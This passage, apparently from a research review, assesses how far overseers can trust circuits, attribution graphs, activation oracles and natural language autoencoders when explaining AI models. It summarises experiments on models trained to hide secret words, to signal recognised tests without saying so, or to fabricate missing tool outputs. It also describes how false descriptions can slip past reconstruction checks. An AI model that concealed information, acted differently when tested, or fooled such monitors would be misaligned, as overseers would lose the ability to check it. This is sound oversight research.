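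The settings of the search can matter even more than the data. In one task, the model must complete a range of years with a later year than the first. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. Yet their answers differed from the full model's about equally often, 19% and 20% of the time. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is the only good explanation, or the right one.

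The overlap figures are for circuits that cover whole datasets, while the exact effects are for single prompts. An overseer explaining one output should measure the effects on the prompt that produced it instead of relying on a published circuit for the general behaviour. Researchers who use circuits to check a model's written reasoning should do the same.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

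*Certified Circuits* addresses the sensitivity to the choice of examples. The method deletes each example from the dataset at random with probability p and searches for a circuit in what is left. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps a component only if the component appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, after allowing for sampling error. With 99.9% confidence, the component then stays in the circuit after any r changes to the dataset, where

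r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down.

A change can add, remove or replace one example. The main image experiments use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so the formula gives 1.17 and the guarantee covers a single change. Raising p to 0.99 would extend it to 59 changes, but each search would then use only about 1% of the examples. The resampling that Méloux and colleagues used leaves out about 37% of a dataset on average, so a guarantee for one change is far too small to rule out the instability they found.

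The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset used to find the circuit. It doesn't establish that the circuit explains any particular input, or that it would still work if that input changed slightly. *Certified Circuits* cites separate work by Hadad and colleagues that certifies a fixed circuit against small input changes, but so far only for small image models.

The reported accuracy gains need careful interpretation. Certified circuits correctly classified 95% of standard photographs, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, certified circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 7% for the full network.

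Each circuit belongs to one class, however, and the test uses only images of that class. A crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would get a perfect score. The circuits also correctly classify many difficult photographs that the full network gets wrong, so they can't be a faithful account of what the network did on those photographs. An overseer investigating one of the network's mistakes there would learn little from the circuit.

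### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it avoids averaging over a dataset. Researchers often build these graphs from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, so the graph can trace features from one layer to the next. The graph represents each transcoder's error as an error node, whose value is the difference between the layer's actual output and the transcoder's prediction. The graph therefore shows how much an error node contributed, but not what that contribution means.

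Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) uses two scores to summarise how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output.

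Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from feature A and 20% from an error node, while A gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is the weighted average of the non-error shares of the output's input (0.8, with weight 1) and A's input (0.5, with weight 0.8), which is (0.8 + 0.4)/1.8 = 0.67. The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit for A, even though half of A's input comes from an error node.

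Both scores can be calculated for a single prompt, and a low score is a clear warning. A high score doesn't show that the features have the right labels. These graphs also hold the model's attention pattern fixed, so they can't show why the model drew information from one word and not another.

### When a relative error misleads

Contributions in a complete graph add up exactly to the quantity being explained. Researchers drop small contributions to keep the graph manageable and report the resulting gap as a percentage of the total. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports this gap for 86 graphs from the image generator FLUX.1, each explaining the input to one transcoder feature at one position and step. The features came from both the part of the model that processes the image and the part that processes the prompt. The gaps ranged from less than 0.1% to almost 30%.

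A gap may be a high percentage of the total only because the total is small. For image features, the median gap was 3.1 units and the median total was 50.5, so a typical gap was about 6% of the total. The same 3.1 units would be 29% of a total of 10.8, although the graph would have lost no more. Mazur and colleagues attribute much of the range in these percentages to such differences in the total. In SAEs, massive activations cause the opposite problem by making the denominator so large that a serious error looks negligible.

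A total can be small because large contributions cancel. If features contribute +40 and −37, the total is 3. A gap of 0.6 is then 20% of the total but less than 1% of 77, the sum of the contributions' absolute values. An overseer who sees a high relative error should therefore look at the gap in its original units and compare it with that sum. The gap still matters when explaining why the total was positive, since a missing contribution of −4 would have reversed its sign.

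A low relative error can mislead too. On some graphs, removing more contributions brought the sum closer to the total, because the newly removed contributions happened to offset those already missing. The sum also includes the error nodes, so a graph made entirely of error nodes could have a relative error of zero. Mazur and colleagues therefore report the share of the total that came from each source. For prompt features, other features supplied 84% on average and error nodes 3.5%. For image features, the shares were 46% and 30%. They advise readers to treat the image-feature graphs as explaining about half of the total.

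They also tested the graphs on the original model by removing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on other features. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for the image graphs and 0.55 for the prompt graphs, even though error nodes played a much smaller part in the prompt graphs. The prompt graphs did about as well on the largest effects but ranked the smaller ones poorly. The correlation for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, so an overseer relying on one graph should remove a few of its main features from the model and check whether the predicted effects occur.

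## Confidence scores for activation oracles

An activation oracle answers in words and, unlike an SAE, produces no reconstruction to compare with the original activation. Evidence that an answer is wrong has to come from other sources, such as the probabilities the oracle assigned to the words in its answer or the answers it gives when asked the same question again.

### How an oracle reads an activation

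In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) usually start the oracle and the target model from the same chat model, then train a separate small set of extra weights for each.

The target model first processes a prompt, and the researcher records its activations at one layer, for example at the last ten tokens. The oracle then receives a separate prompt with the layer number, a placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question. At an early layer of the oracle, software changes the oracle's own activation r at each placeholder to

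r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖,

where h is the recorded activation. If r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and an h of (0, 20) changes it to (3, 9). An h of (0, 2) would have the same effect, because the oracle receives only the direction of h. After this step the oracle writes its answer in the usual way.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. These consisted of questions about the target model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of the examples taught the oracles to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues therefore list the lack of calibration as a limitation and warn that an oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

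### The secret-word task

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether they could add the missing confidence scores afterwards. Each target model was trained to conceal a secret word, and it gives hints about the word without writing it. The oracle reads the target's activations on a prompt such as "Hint me" and has to name the word. Twenty secret words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question give 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The four oracles came from the openly released Qwen and Gemma model families and had 8 to 27 billion parameters.

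The prompts never contain the word. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all twenty words, so the oracle could be right at most 5% of the time.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to compute a confidence c:

- Answer probability: the oracle writes its answer, and c = p(t₁) · p(t₂) · …, the product of the probabilities of the answer word's tokens.
- Agreement: the oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and c = m/20, where m is the number of times the most common answer appears.
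- Written number: after answering, the oracle rates its confidence from 0 to 100 in writing. If it writes n, then c = n/100.
- Label scoring: the oracle has to rate its confidence with one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". Each label gets a score s, the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and c = exp(s for "very high") / Σ exp(s), summed over the five labels.
- Forced choice: each of the 20 candidate words gets a score s in the same way. The answer is the word with the highest score, and c = exp(s for that word) / Σ exp(s), summed over the 20 words.

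The table gives the range over the four oracles, with agreement measured at a sampling temperature of 1.0. (Temperature controls how random the samples are.)

| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
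| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

Among the methods that let the oracle answer freely, agreement has the most dependable calibration, because its worst calibration error is lower than the others'. But on Gemma-2-9B, agreement had an error of 0.18, compared with 0.04 for answer probability.

### Two answers about "blue"

In an example from Torrielli and colleagues, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave one right and one wrong answer about a target model that hides the word "blue", and wrote 100% as its confidence in both. Agreement, the share of 20 samples that gave the same answer, was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. An overseer who acts on any confidence above 50% would act on both answers using the written number, but only on the right one using agreement. The average squared error is 0.5 for the written number and (0.25² + 0.10²)/2 ≈ 0.04 for agreement.

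Agreement has an AUROC of 0.85 on this oracle, so when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one scores higher about 15% of the time. The confidence number that the oracle writes has an AUROC of 0.40, so it tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

Agreement measures how likely the oracle is to repeat an answer, and the temperature determines how closely agreement matches the chance that the answer is right. At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle mostly repeated one answer whether or not it was right, and the calibration error was 0.61. At 1.75, the error was 0.04 and accuracy was almost the same. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across oracles. Torrielli and colleagues suggest setting the temperature so that average agreement equals accuracy on a few secret words with known answers, and found that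 five words were enough.

### Why scoring labels works better than asking for a number

Label scoring also involves asking the oracle about its confidence, but it separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the written number does, because written text shows only the most likely choice. When the oracle has to pick a label, it picks "very high" on nearly every sample, but the probability of that label varies. Suppose "very high" has a probability of 0.9 after one answer and 0.5 after another, with the rest spread over the lower labels. The oracle would write "very high" both times, while label scoring would give 0.9 and 0.5.

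Torrielli and colleagues think the oracle's tendency to state high confidence regardless of the question comes from its training as a chat model. The most likely label is as uninformative as the written number, so the improvement must come from reading the probabilities, not from replacing numbers with words.

Yes-or-no questions show the same effect. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle whether a target model's reasoning was sycophantic (favouring what the user wanted to hear). The oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But the gap between its raw scores for "Yes" and "No" distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic reasoning with an AUROC of 0.83.

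### Choosing from a list

Forced choice improves the answers as well as the confidence. When the oracles answered freely, at least 98% of their wrong answers named none of the twenty candidate words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Forced choice found the secret word in 32–48% of these cases.

Generic words take probability away from the right answer. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.50. Among 20 candidate words, which don't include "secret", it gives "blue" 0.12, "moon" 0.03 and the other 18 a total of 0.05. Its free answer would be "secret". Forced choice counts only the candidates, so "blue" ranks first with 0.12/0.20 = 60%.

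This also makes the confidence depend on the list. If an auditor left out "blue", the score for "moon" would rise from 15% to 38%, even though the oracle's output hadn't changed. Torrielli and colleagues always included the right word, so their results don't show how high forced-choice confidence would be without it. With the full list, at least 90% of the most confident half of each oracle's answers were right.

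An auditor with labelled answers but no list can recalibrate the answer probability. It then does about as well as agreement and needs one answer instead of twenty. However, the recalibration may not carry over to a new secret. On Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.02 when the labelled and test samples covered the same words. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from 0.17 to 0.13. The same procedure raised the error of agreement from 0.06 to 0.09. The words that are hard to read also differ between oracles. With agreement, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "rock" 12% of the time, and the Gemma-3-27B oracle found it 59% of the time.

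### Accepting only answers that recur

Bauer and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and accept the result only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this filter raised the share of accepted answers that were right from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the share of questions answered fell to 19.4%.

Out of 1,000 questions, an unfiltered oracle would get 466 right and 534 wrong. With the filter, it would answer 194 and get about 183 of them right. The filter removes almost all the wrong answers, but also about 280 right ones. It is useful to an overseer who needs one dependable fact, but less useful to an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden problem, because it rejects about four in five answers and a rejected answer doesn't mean the target model is safe.

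### Vague answers and text inversion

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on tasks closer to real safety work. They asked an oracle what the target model was unsure about while the target reasoned through problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A language model judge rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. One frequent answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. Other answers were specific but wrong. For example, while the target model worked out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

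Agreement between samples may not reveal that an answer is vague or wrong, because twenty samples could all give the same safe generality or repeat the same error. When Jakkli and colleagues asked which number the target model was about to output, the oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even for problems whose answers were −8369 and 138.

A right answer can also mislead if it doesn't come from the target's internal state. Most of the oracle's training examples ask for nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text around an activation and paraphrase it, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. To test this, they gave the target model puzzles with and without a key fact, but kept the words identical where the oracle read the activations. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. In the secret-word task, text inversion can only produce wrong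 answers, because the nearby text never contains the word. In an ordinary audit, it could produce a high-confidence right answer that the auditor could have got by reading the transcript.

The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked about three topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 tests with the target's activations and in 7 of 9 without them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the workshop version of this study, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check. An overseer can run this check on a single answer, and if the answer stays the same, it is not evidence about the target's internal state.

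The two groups disagree about sycophancy. Jakkli and colleagues found an AUROC of at most 0.60 on twenty prompts, ten with a hint about the user's preference and ten without. Bauer and colleagues attribute such weak results to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". But a constant bias toward "No" doesn't lower an AUROC calculated from probabilities, so this explanation works only if the lower figure came from written answers. The difference might also come from the data or the model.

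### Confident errors

Some safety questions have only two possible answers, so the auditor can always list them all. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses an oracle's answer to a yes-or-no question as a second check on models that deny having a hidden goal. The score is P(No)/(P(Yes) + P(No)).

Scoring a complete list of answers doesn't guarantee a useful confidence score. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its reply when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and used the difference between the two answers' scores to predict whether the sign would appear. Over four benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.72, with a median of 0.63. The same base model without oracle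 training reached 0.58 with its best version of the question. These figures measure how well the oracle detects a belief, while those of Torrielli and colleagues measure how well confidence predicts a correct answer, so they aren't directly comparable. With an AUROC this close to chance, the oracle's score would be little help in deciding whether the model had recognised a test when it wrote a particular reply.

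An oracle can also remain confident when it fails to report information present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that hide a secret word. When the target models gave helpful clues, a standard oracle named the word 94% of the time, but an oracle trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. These specially trained oracles often remained confident while favouring a different word. A simple classifier could still recover the secret from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had received the information but left it out of its answer. All five confidence scores are calculated from the oracle's output, so they could stay high in such a case.

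### Neither a list nor labels

An auditor looking for an unknown objective can't list the possible answers and has no labelled examples. Torrielli and colleagues argue that ranking then matters more than calibration, because the auditor will check the most confident answers by hand. They recommend agreement at a temperature of 1.0, which had an AUROC of at least 0.72 on every oracle.

Their experiment made this case easier than a real audit in three ways. For three of the four oracles, they chose the layer that gave the most right answers, which requires knowing the answers. The choice matters, since accuracy on Qwen3.6-27B was 41% at one layer and 6% at another. They also used the list of candidates to pick the answer word out of the oracle's response. Finally, every target model had a secret, so the results don't show how confident an oracle would be about a model without one. False alarms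 could be common, since in the puzzle test by Jakkli and colleagues, the oracle reported that information was missing 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

Secrets that researchers plant may also be unusually easy for an oracle to read. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations, and the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure before the model's text had visibly changed. They suggest that narrow training might leave a similarly strong trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results on specially trained models depend strongly on the training method. Karvonen and colleagues call their benchmarks simplified and narrow.

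Open-ended descriptions are a further problem because software can count how often a word recurs but can't easily tell whether two sentences agree. In one case, the target model was counting ways to arrange plates, and the oracle described it as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". A second sample might mention arrangements of books. Someone would have to decide whether the two samples agree because both mention arrangements, or disagree because the objects differ. Bauer and colleagues found language-model judges noisy on open-ended answers, so using them to decide would add errors.

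An auditor can stay closer to the conditions that Torrielli and colleagues tested by asking the oracle for one short fact at a time, or by testing a suspicion with a choice between named alternatives. When Jakkli and colleagues offered four descriptions of why a model had changed course, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text at that point. The test had just 15 questions. For a longer description, the auditor would need a separate score for each claim, since high agreement on "arrangements" is not evidence about "BANANA".

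## Which claims in a natural language autoencoder's description to believe

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question from the overseer. Its description has several short passages, each containing several claims, so the overseer needs to judge the claims one by one. Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA also reconstructs the activation from its description, and the reconstruction error is an obvious candidate for a reliability score.

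### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves of an NLA from copies of the target model. The describing model receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes four or five passages about that activation. The rebuilding model reads only the description. It stops at the layer the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into a guess at the original. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the guess, training minimises the average of

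‖h − R(z)‖².

Activations are first rescaled to length 1, so only their direction affects the loss. If the guess also has length 1, the loss is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the guess and the original. A perfect guess has a loss of 0, and a guess 22° off has a loss of about 0.15.

Training starts with an imitation stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. Both halves of the NLA learn from these guesses. The describing model then writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to the closest reconstructions. A penalty keeps their style close to that of the imitation stage. The finished NLAs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30–40% after the imitation stage.

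This loss doesn't require a description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. In a well-known philosophical example, "the man drinking a martini" can direct a listener to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

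### Themes, repetition and deletion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that distinguish an NLA's true claims from its false ones. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from its descriptions and compare each with the text.

Broad claims were right more often than specific ones. About 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. Claims about themes are safer partly because they rule out fewer possibilities, which can also make them less useful, as with a claim that a document is in English.

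Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim from the final one. But mistakes can recur too, as they can in an oracle's repeated answers, especially since neighbouring activations share much of their content.

The third test deletes a claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. But the results were noisy for individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rebuilding model only a weak check on a single claim.

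### How many claims lack support

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. A language-model judge split each description into claims and checked each one against the text up to the point where the activation was taken. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% of the claims for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B.

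In one case, the text gave the real name behind a stage name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". An overseer could correctly conclude that the text was giving someone's real name, but would be wrong to believe any of the three names.

The descriptions still carried a lot of information. A model given only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

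These figures probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the target model, because a claim can be unsupported by the text and still be true of the activation. When the NLA described a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit", Claude hadn't yet written that word, so a judge given only the first line could have marked the claim as unsupported.

In two studies, confabulation didn't fall as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three models and tracked an index that combines unsupported claims with faults in the writing. The index rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both quantities rose over the course of training, so the correlations don't show that one caused the other. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

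*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment that separates reconstruction from truth more directly. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary guesses in the imitation stage and the other with deliberately implausible ones, and kept everything else the same. The NLAs recovered 70% and 68% of the variance, respectively, but a language-model judge accepted 7.6% of the claims from the ordinary NLA and only 0.7% from the other. The ordinary NLA's share had been 21% before reinforcement learning began. These results come from one small model and depend on the judge, but one could hardly have inferred the tenfold difference in accuracy from a difference of two percentage points in reconstruction.

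### Choosing between two descriptions

An overseer who doubts a claim could write an alternative description, rebuild an activation from each version, and believe the version whose reconstruction is closer to the original activation. Denamganaï tested this procedure on the released natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 real conversations.

When the alternatives were descriptions of activations from other conversations, the right description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the right description, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and kept only the alternatives that a judge confirmed had changed the meaning. The original description won 60.2% of these comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%. Changing the claim also barely affected how often a description could be matched to the right activation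 from among 40, which was 94.9% of the time for the altered descriptions and 95.0% for the originals.

The result is imprecise because only 35 conversations had suitable alternatives. It also rests on the assumption that the original description is true, which the findings of Lek and colleagues make doubtful for this model. Suppose both claims were false in half the comparisons, and the original won half of those by chance. It would then have won about 70% of the rest, since the average of 50% and 70% is 60%. Even 70% would be weak evidence for a single claim.

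The rebuilding model may also hold more information than this procedure extracts. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on the rebuilding model's output to tell original descriptions from reworded ones with the same meaning. The classifier ranked the pairs correctly 90% of the time, compared with 53% when they were ranked by closeness to the original activation. Denamganaï hasn't yet tried the classifier on false claims.

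### Why one false claim barely changes the reconstruction error

A false claim is hard to detect because replacing one token in the description changes the rebuilt activation by much less than the existing reconstruction error. In Denamganaï's measurements, the rebuilt activation was typically 22° away from the original before anyone edited the description, and replacing one token moved it by only 1.6°.

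The direction of that movement matters as well as its size. If it pointed straight away from the original activation, the error would grow from 22° to 23.6°. In fact, the movement was almost perpendicular to the existing error, at an angle of 87.8°. This is unsurprising in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For such small angles, the old error and the movement behave roughly like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the new error is about

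√(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06°.

The calculated increase of 0.06° matches the average Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim. Substituting a description of a different activation increased the error by 23.86°, about 400 times as much.

Harmless changes in wording can easily hide an increase of 0.06° in error. When a language model lightly reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the error grew by 1.78° on average. A false claim in the NLA's own words would therefore usually produce a lower error than a true description in someone else's. An overseer who writes an alternative should change as few words as possible, and even then a small difference in error is weak evidence.

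### Details that the activation doesn't contain

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reversed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reversing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the claims. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

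Many of the details may be missing from the activation. Dingeto trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts directly from it. Their accuracy above chance was about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the general subject. If so, a describing model that has learned to write detailed passages would have to make up the missing details.

A false claim can also be important for reconstruction. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace records, where the content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the describing and rebuilding models developed private codes, false words that the rebuilding model had learned to associate with particular activations. Deleting such a word damages the reconstruction, so the deletion test would treat the damage as evidence that the word is true. Dingeto exposed the codes by switching to a rebuilding model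 that had never trained with the describing model. The share of coded words that mattered for reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to matter.

The released NLAs show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. In Denamganaï's test, the median rewording did only 2% as much damage as substituting a description of another activation. However, 5% of the rewordings did more than 25% as much damage, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the rest.

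Some specific claims do come from the activation. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the released NLAs to models that were each trained to conceal one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The models read identical prompts that contained none of the three words. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain that difference, because the text was the same. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also recovered most of the secret words by describing the difference between the trained model's activation and the original model's.

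An overseer could use the same comparison to check a claim about a fine-tuned model, by also running the NLA on the original model with the same text. If the claim appears repeatedly for only one of the models, it probably reflects a real difference between their activations. A claim that appears for both may still be true, but it isn't evidence of anything the fine-tuning added.

### Rewarding accurate claims

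The most direct remedy is to reward the describing model for claims that turn out to be true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations from 1 to 9. The judge checked claims about the text against the text itself, and claims about what would come next against four sampled continuations. If s is the judge's score, the reward increased by

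β(s − 5)/4,

with β set so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward.

When Bazzani and Mossing used this reward throughout training, the describing model learned to avoid errors by being vague. One text was about a Korean language event with gift cards from Cornell as a prize. The standard NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge called it an "academic event or presentation announcement" at what was likely a university, which is accurate but much less informative than a correct, specific description would be.

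The researchers therefore limited the reward to the last 50 rounds of training, after 500 rounds without it. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The NLA became worse at reporting concepts that they had added to the activations, but its other results didn't clearly get worse.

The judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. A description could therefore become more accurate about the text while its claims about the model's thinking stayed as unreliable as before. The improvement might also make an overseer more willing to believe those unreliable claims.

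### A richer reconstruction test

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Under the standard loss, a true and useful claim can leave the average error unchanged. For example, suppose activations are equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly narrows the possibilities to right and left. The rebuilding model still has to pick one direction. If it picks right, the squared error is 0 when the answer is right and 4 when it is left, an average of 2. Without the description, the possible errors would be 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so ruling out half the possibilities does not improve the loss.

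Flow-NLA gives the rebuilding model the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the model then has to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, knowing that the original points either right or left is enough to tell that it points right. The describing model's reward depends on how much its text helps across many noise levels.

The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

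| Target model | Released NLA | Standard NLA retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with the retrained standard NLAs, but most claims still lacked support in every case. The descriptions remained about as useful for identifying the text's topic and other properties. For predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, they were slightly worse on Qwen and Apertus and slightly better on Gemma. Flow-NLA rewards information about the activation rather than truth, so false wording can still earn a reward if it helps remove the noise.

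### Training the target model so that a probe can check claims

Dingeto's remedy changes the target model rather than the describing model. During the target model's training, small extra predictors must predict chosen facts from its activations, such as which of 64 words appeared recently. This pushes the target model to store those facts in a form that a simple probe can read. An overseer can then fit a new probe and use it to check the description.

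Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on a version of the model trained without the extra predictors. It detected 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. The NLA's descriptions also improved, from almost none of the stated words being true to 44–46%, but the probe was still much more reliable. Any loss in the model's ordinary language performance was too small to distinguish from zero.

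The probe also worked in a test where the reconstruction score failed. Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with whichever false one gives the best reconstruction. This removed about 87% of the reconstruction penalty for lying. The probe still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.95, because it reads the activation and the attacker could change only the text. On the ordinary model, the same kind of probe did no better than chance.

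These benefits apply only to facts the developers choose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better on the specially trained model than on the ordinary one (0.66 against 0.70). The extra predictors have to be part of the target model's training, so an outside auditor can't add them to a finished model, and a few hundred steps of further training without them weaken the effect. The probe also shows only that the activation contains a fact. Replacing the stored content barely changed the model's behaviour in Dingeto's test, so a claim can pass the check but still describe something the model doesn't use.

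### Claims about the model's thinking

Most of these tests concern claims about the input text, which an overseer can check by reading it. But an NLA is worth running for its claims about what the model plans, suspects or intends, and those often can't be checked against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their findings about themes, repetition and deletion apply only to claims about the text. A repeated claim about a model's intentions may be more trustworthy than an isolated one, but their experiment didn't test that. Denamganaï leaves open whether the rebuilding model would do better or worse on such claims.

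Researchers can instead change the circumstances and see whether the descriptions change as expected. After Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, Claude's NLA descriptions mentioned testing less often, or no more often, than before. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that some internal state differs between the two kinds of prompt. That state could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief that Claude is being tested.

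The model's behaviour can settle some claims about its reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then removed the hint to see whether it had caused the wrong answer. A judge used the NLA's description to estimate whether the hint was responsible. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of NLA training, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. They suggest an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

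The results for invented facts were more encouraging. Qwen received tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and the test used only the cases in which it made up the missing information without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". The false-alarm rate was about 1% in transcripts where Qwen had invented nothing, so an explicit reference to fabrication deserves attention. The absence of such a reference is much weaker evidence, and the detection rate varied greatly between training runs.

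An overseer can also test a claim by editing it, as in the rabbit experiment. For the instructions that rewarded even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. Adding the vector from this edit made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the objection that it simply promoted a word is weaker here than in the rabbit experiment.

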